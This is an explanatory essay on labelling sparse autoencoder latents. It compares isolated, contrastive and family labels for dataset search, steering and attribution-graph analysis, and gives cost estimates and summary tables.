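A sample of 1,200 latents would be reasonable for testing relational labels, judging by He et al.'s comparison of labels for the same 300 latents. They resampled those latents 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. An advantage of 4.7 percentage points over labels written by GPT-5, on a test of whether labels lead to activating texts, had a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.0. Four times as many latents would roughly halve the width of such an interval. A test of relational labels should resample whole families, because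 siblings' results aren't independent.

With 1,200 latents, four labels and 120 texts, the judge makes 576,000 decisions. These would cost about $34 at Paulo and colleagues' estimated price for detection with a Llama 70b judge. Repeating everything on a copy of the model with random weights would double that cost and require training SAEs for the copy.

If the relational and shuffled labels both beat the isolated ones by the same amount, the instruction to contrast was enough and finding neighbours was unnecessary. If relational labels score better only on the four neighbours that the explainer saw, they describe particular boundaries and will need rewriting when the dictionary gains a new sibling. A gain on all eight neighbours that is larger in the trained model than in the random copy would be the strongest evidence for relational labels. A smaller picking test with people could then check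 whether the longer labels also help human readers.

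## Using relational labels in search, steering and circuit analysis

People use labels to search texts, change a model's behaviour and explain how a model reached an answer. None of the studies discussed here compared users given relational labels with users given isolated ones on these tasks. The evidence comes from researchers who encountered similar latents during one of these tasks and had to work around them.

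### Comparing datasets and searching them

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit they built that uses latents as tags for documents. They run each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest activation of every latent in an SAE from Goodfire. This turns the document into a list of 65,536 numbers, one per latent, most of them zero. Of these latents, 61,521 have labels. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the documents, so researchers can use the same SAE to compare the output of many models.

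To find how two datasets differ, the researchers compute the share of documents in each on which a latent fires. They keep up to 200 latents with the largest differences, all above three percentage points. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post on the project, notes that many latents are noisy or fire on similar text, so someone reading the labels would probably see the same difference several times.

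The researchers have Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel each of these latents from ten documents that activate it and ten that don't. Gemini then gets the new descriptions, along with one activating and one non-activating document per latent, and writes at most ten hypotheses about the difference. It is told to make the hypotheses clearly distinct, and it lists the latents that support each one. The result is close to a family summary, but the family includes only latents relevant to one question.

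A judge then checks every response for each hypothesis. When the researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other frontier models, the largest confirmed difference was that it politely offers further help, which it did 46.3 percentage points more often than the next model. Another hypothesis, at 45.6 points, was that it asks for more context with phrases like "let me know". Both hypotheses could easily describe the same sentences, so the merging step may have left one difference split in two. Comparing the documents on which the two sets of latents fire would show whether it did.

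Generating the hypotheses for three such comparisons took 3.5 million tokens, while two methods in which a language model compared the responses directly took 25.3 and 27.5 million. Gemini used 1.1 million of the 3.5 million tokens, or about 1,800 per latent if each comparison used all 200 latents. The reduction comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the merging contributed.

The toolkit also looks for unexpected correlations, such as emojis in Croatian text. It measures how often two latents occur in the same document with *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

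$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

NPMI is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only ever occur together. If two latents each fire on 100 of 5,000 documents and share 50, their NPMI is $\ln 25/\ln 100\approx0.70$. To remove obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar embeddings. This filter fails when an explainer has described near-duplicates in different words. Jiang and colleagues found pairs that occurred together mostly on the same or adjacent tokens, often because poor labels hid that both latents referred to the same concept. Contrastive labels would help, because an explainer that sees both latents will probably use the same words for what they share. Checking for shared tokens also works and needs no labels.

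To retrieve texts, the toolkit embeds a query, finds latents with similar labels, and ranks the texts by how strongly those latents fire. On six datasets of 10,000 texts each, this method generally matched or beat ordinary text embeddings at finding texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the embedding method returned a text about loops, whereas the SAE method returned a text that repeats itself.

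Isolated labels are usually enough for this kind of search, since broad labels miss fewer texts. Contrastive labels could cause errors, because the embedding of "coffee as a drink, not as a crop" may be close to that of a query about growing coffee. The safest fix is to store the contrast in a separate field and leave it out of the search index.

Family summaries may be more useful for clustering documents. The toolkit can restrict clustering to latents whose labels match a phrase, which let the researchers group 1,000 solutions to maths problems by style of reasoning instead of subject. But the same method failed to recover the emotion labels on tweets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if an SAE has many more latents for sadness than for surprise, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness instead. Suppose two sad posts each activate three sadness latents and share one, while two surprised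 posts both activate the only surprise latent. The Jaccard similarity is 1/5 for the sad pair and 1 for the surprised pair. Replacing each family with a single entry that records whether any of its latents is active would make both similarities 1. Nobody has tested this on the tweets, and ordinary embeddings failed on them too, so uneven splitting can't be the only problem.

### Whether siblings steer alike

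*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it writes, in order to change what it writes. A common method fixes one latent's activation at a chosen value $\alpha$ and leaves everything else alone, including the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(\alpha-f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

When a latent is set to a large value $\alpha$, the effect depends almost entirely on its decoder direction, not its original activation. Suppose P1 and P2 have the same direction and fire at strength 1. Setting either to 100 adds 99 times that direction where the latent fires and 100 times elsewhere, so the two interventions are practically the same. But setting P1 to $\alpha=0$ removes its contribution only where it fires. A contrastive label based on firing therefore helps a user predict what will change when they switch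 a latent off, but is little help in predicting the effect of amplifying it.

Siblings with similar labels don't always have the same direction, though, and Ronge and colleagues' coffee latents from different layers had different effects when amplified. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on siblings within a dictionary. Steering methods often score each latent by how differently it fires on desired and undesired outputs, then use the highest-scoring latents. Liu and colleagues suspected that splitting leaves some useful siblings with low scores. They trained a linear classifier on the same outputs and compared its direction with the latents' directions. Most low-ranked latents had directions unlike the classifier's, but a few were very similar to it.

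One steering method takes the highest-ranked latents and adds each one's nearest neighbours by decoder cosine, chosen from a somewhat longer list of candidates. It keeps the total number of latents the same and reduces a neighbour's strength in proportion to its cosine with the closest core latent. The tests covered four ways of scoring latents, three tasks and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in making Llama's output less toxic. Several gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, including one of 0.02 points.

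The gains suggest that close siblings often push the model in a common, useful direction. The steering used whole sets of latents, so the results don't show that any two siblings are interchangeable. For this task, a family list with decoder cosines would be more useful than contrastive labels.

### Labels that predict steering

A label based on what makes a latent fire can also mislead a user about what that single latent does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which influence the next tokens. One of their latents fires strongly on "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". They found that latents steered more coherently when they had a high *output score*, which measures influence on the next token and is computed from one run of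 the model. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 9b latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description and its detection score is only 0.6.

Statistical association also does not reliably predict the sign of an effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the coefficients used to select directions had the opposite sign to the steering effect for 21% to 50% of pairs, depending on the setting, and 50% is chance level.

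Many of these studies use AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model separately rates steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that describes both what activates a latent and what amplifying it does. A judge used these descriptions to select steerable latents from 500 latent-concept pairs in Gemma-2-2B. The area under the curve of steering score against share of pairs kept was 30.5% larger than with selection by output score, and 23.2% larger than with no selection.

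If both percentages refer to the same area, selecting latents by output score did about 6% worse than no selection, which conflicts with Arad and colleagues' result. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), selecting latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token also beat the output score on all three models tested. The output score is therefore a weak basis for a label, and examples of the steered text are better evidence.

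*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) improved steering by matching latents in Gemma 2 9b to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and keeping the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights. Asking the model to include the concept still worked better. When the paper tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, scores were close to the low ones that AxBench originally reported.

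Part of the improvement comes from the choice of latents, since the chosen latents beat random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. The tags are also common topics with short names, which may be easier to steer towards than a typical latent's label.

Jørgensen and Hansen's matching of latents to tags also provides parent-child information without an extra step. It scores a latent by precision, the share of the posts it picks out that have the tag, and by recall, the share of tagged posts it picks out. They note that a latent with a high score on one and a low score on the other probably represents a broader or narrower category than the tag. For example, a latent that picks out only baseball posts, but few of them, could be a child of "baseball", perhaps for pitching.

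A label used for steering should therefore include a separate description of the latent's effect on output, such as "amplifying it produces words about reputation", and any contrast with siblings should be about that effect. Paulo and colleagues' *intervention score* could test this description. It measures how much more probable a judge finds a label after reading text written with the latent amplified than after reading ordinary text. For a contrastive label, the comparison text should instead be written with a sibling amplified, as in the picking test for generated text.

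### Naming groups in circuits

An *attribution graph* shows how a model arrived at one output. Its points are the input tokens, the latents or neurons involved and the candidate next tokens, and its links show how much each point contributed to another. Two Anthropic studies from March 2025, one by Ameisen and colleagues and one by Lindsey and colleagues, made these graphs well known. In one example, a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas first represents Texas, then Austin.

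Such a graph can contain many latents that do nearly the same thing, so the researchers group them by hand into *supernodes* with names like "Texas" or "say Austin". A supernode's name is a family summary for one prompt. Its members are grouped by what they do in that computation and might not belong together on a different prompt, so the name shouldn't overwrite their labels in the dictionary.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate both the grouping and the naming. They work with individual neurons, but the method would also accept latents. For each neuron, they measure how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. Two neurons count as similar only if they are similar in both respects:

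$$s=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the cosine similarity between two neurons' input profiles and $b$ is the cosine similarity between their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Suppose two neurons respond to the same tokens ($a=0.9$) but push the output in opposite directions ($b=-0.6$ before clipping). An ordinary average of these two values gives 0.15, so the neurons might still be grouped together, but this formula gives 0.

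On questions about state capitals, with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects. Standard clustering methods put such pairs together 10% to 23% of the time and produced far more uneven groups. The *silhouette score* was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so even these better groups overlapped a lot. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups themselves.

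They judged names by having a model predict, from the description alone, how strongly each input token or output was involved. Across eight groups, the predictions' average correlation with the true values on inputs was 0.78 for human names and 0.77 for model-written descriptions. On outputs, the figures were 0.65 and 0.81. The model had an advantage because Arora and colleagues generated several descriptions and kept the one that scored best. Its description still did worse than the human name on the inputs of "say Austin", at 0.44 against 0.67.

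In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5 mini groups the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then revises the groups. It follows explicit rules that put latents for a concept, latents that promote the word for it and latents that suppress the word into separate groups, and leave weakly related latents ungrouped. This separates latents by role, a distinction that would be hidden if they were all labelled "Texas".

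*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names each latent by rule before grouping, then merges latents with the same role and name. To test the groups, it suppresses the latents named after one entity, amplifies those named after another, and checks the effect on the output. Changing any sufficiently influential latents might alter the answer, so it compares the result with that of a set chosen without regard to names but with the same total influence in the graph. This intervention tests grouping better than a description score does, since a good description can fit a group whose members have unrelated effects.

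### What the labels cost

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues estimated that a million isolated labels would cost $200 with Llama 3.1 70b as the explainer. EleutherAI's figure of $14 for 16,000 latents works out at about $900 per million, so the dollar amounts are rough. Token counts give a more durable comparison. An isolated label with 40 excerpts of 32 tokens needs 1,280 tokens of evidence. The first five rows below apply the $200 rate to a dictionary of a million latents, counting only the excerpts and not the instructions or output.

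| What to write | Excerpt tokens per latent covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated labels for all | 1,280 | $200 |
| Contrastive labels for all, with 20 excerpts from the latent and five from each of four neighbours | 1,280 | $200 |
| Contrastive labels for all, with 40 excerpts from the latent and 40 from each of four neighbours | 6,400 | $1,000 |
| Contrastive labels for 20% of latents, in shared prompts for groups of five, with 20 excerpts each | 640 | $20 |
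| Family summaries for 10% of latents, in families of ten, with ten excerpts each | 320 | $5 |
| An agent like Parkhamchuk and Payne's for 1% of latents | – | $3,900–$17,000 |

Labelling a latent alongside $k$ neighbours, with 40 excerpts from each, costs $k+1$ times as much as an isolated label. Shared prompts avoid this increase, but they need isolated drafts first, so the total cost is about $220 (the first and fourth rows combined).

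Detection scores for the 200,000 latents with new contrastive labels would cost about $1,200 at Paulo and colleagues' rates, and discrimination scores would add to that. It would be cheaper to relabel latents only when a search or comparison returns them, as Jiang and colleagues do, because most latents in a large dictionary may never come up.

### Which label to write

| Task | Most useful label | When an isolated label is enough |
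|---|---|---|
| Finding texts on a subject | Isolated labels, with family membership stored separately | Almost always |
| Comparing datasets | Summary of the latents that differ, with a list of members | When only a few latents differ and their labels are clearly distinct |
| Amplifying a latent | Description of its effect on the output, with a list of siblings by decoder cosine | When someone has checked the effect on generated text |
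| Switching a latent off | Contrastive label, plus parent and child labels if absorption is likely | When the latent has no close neighbours |
| Explaining one output | Supernode names that separate concepts from their promotion and suppression | When the graph has only a handful of latents |

For a new dictionary, it makes sense to start with an isolated label for every latent and a stored list of its neighbours. Contrastive labels can be added later, when two latents with similar labels appear in the same task. Parent-child descriptions are worth writing early for general latents that people use as detectors, because absorption can leave gaps in what these latents detect that an isolated label won't show.
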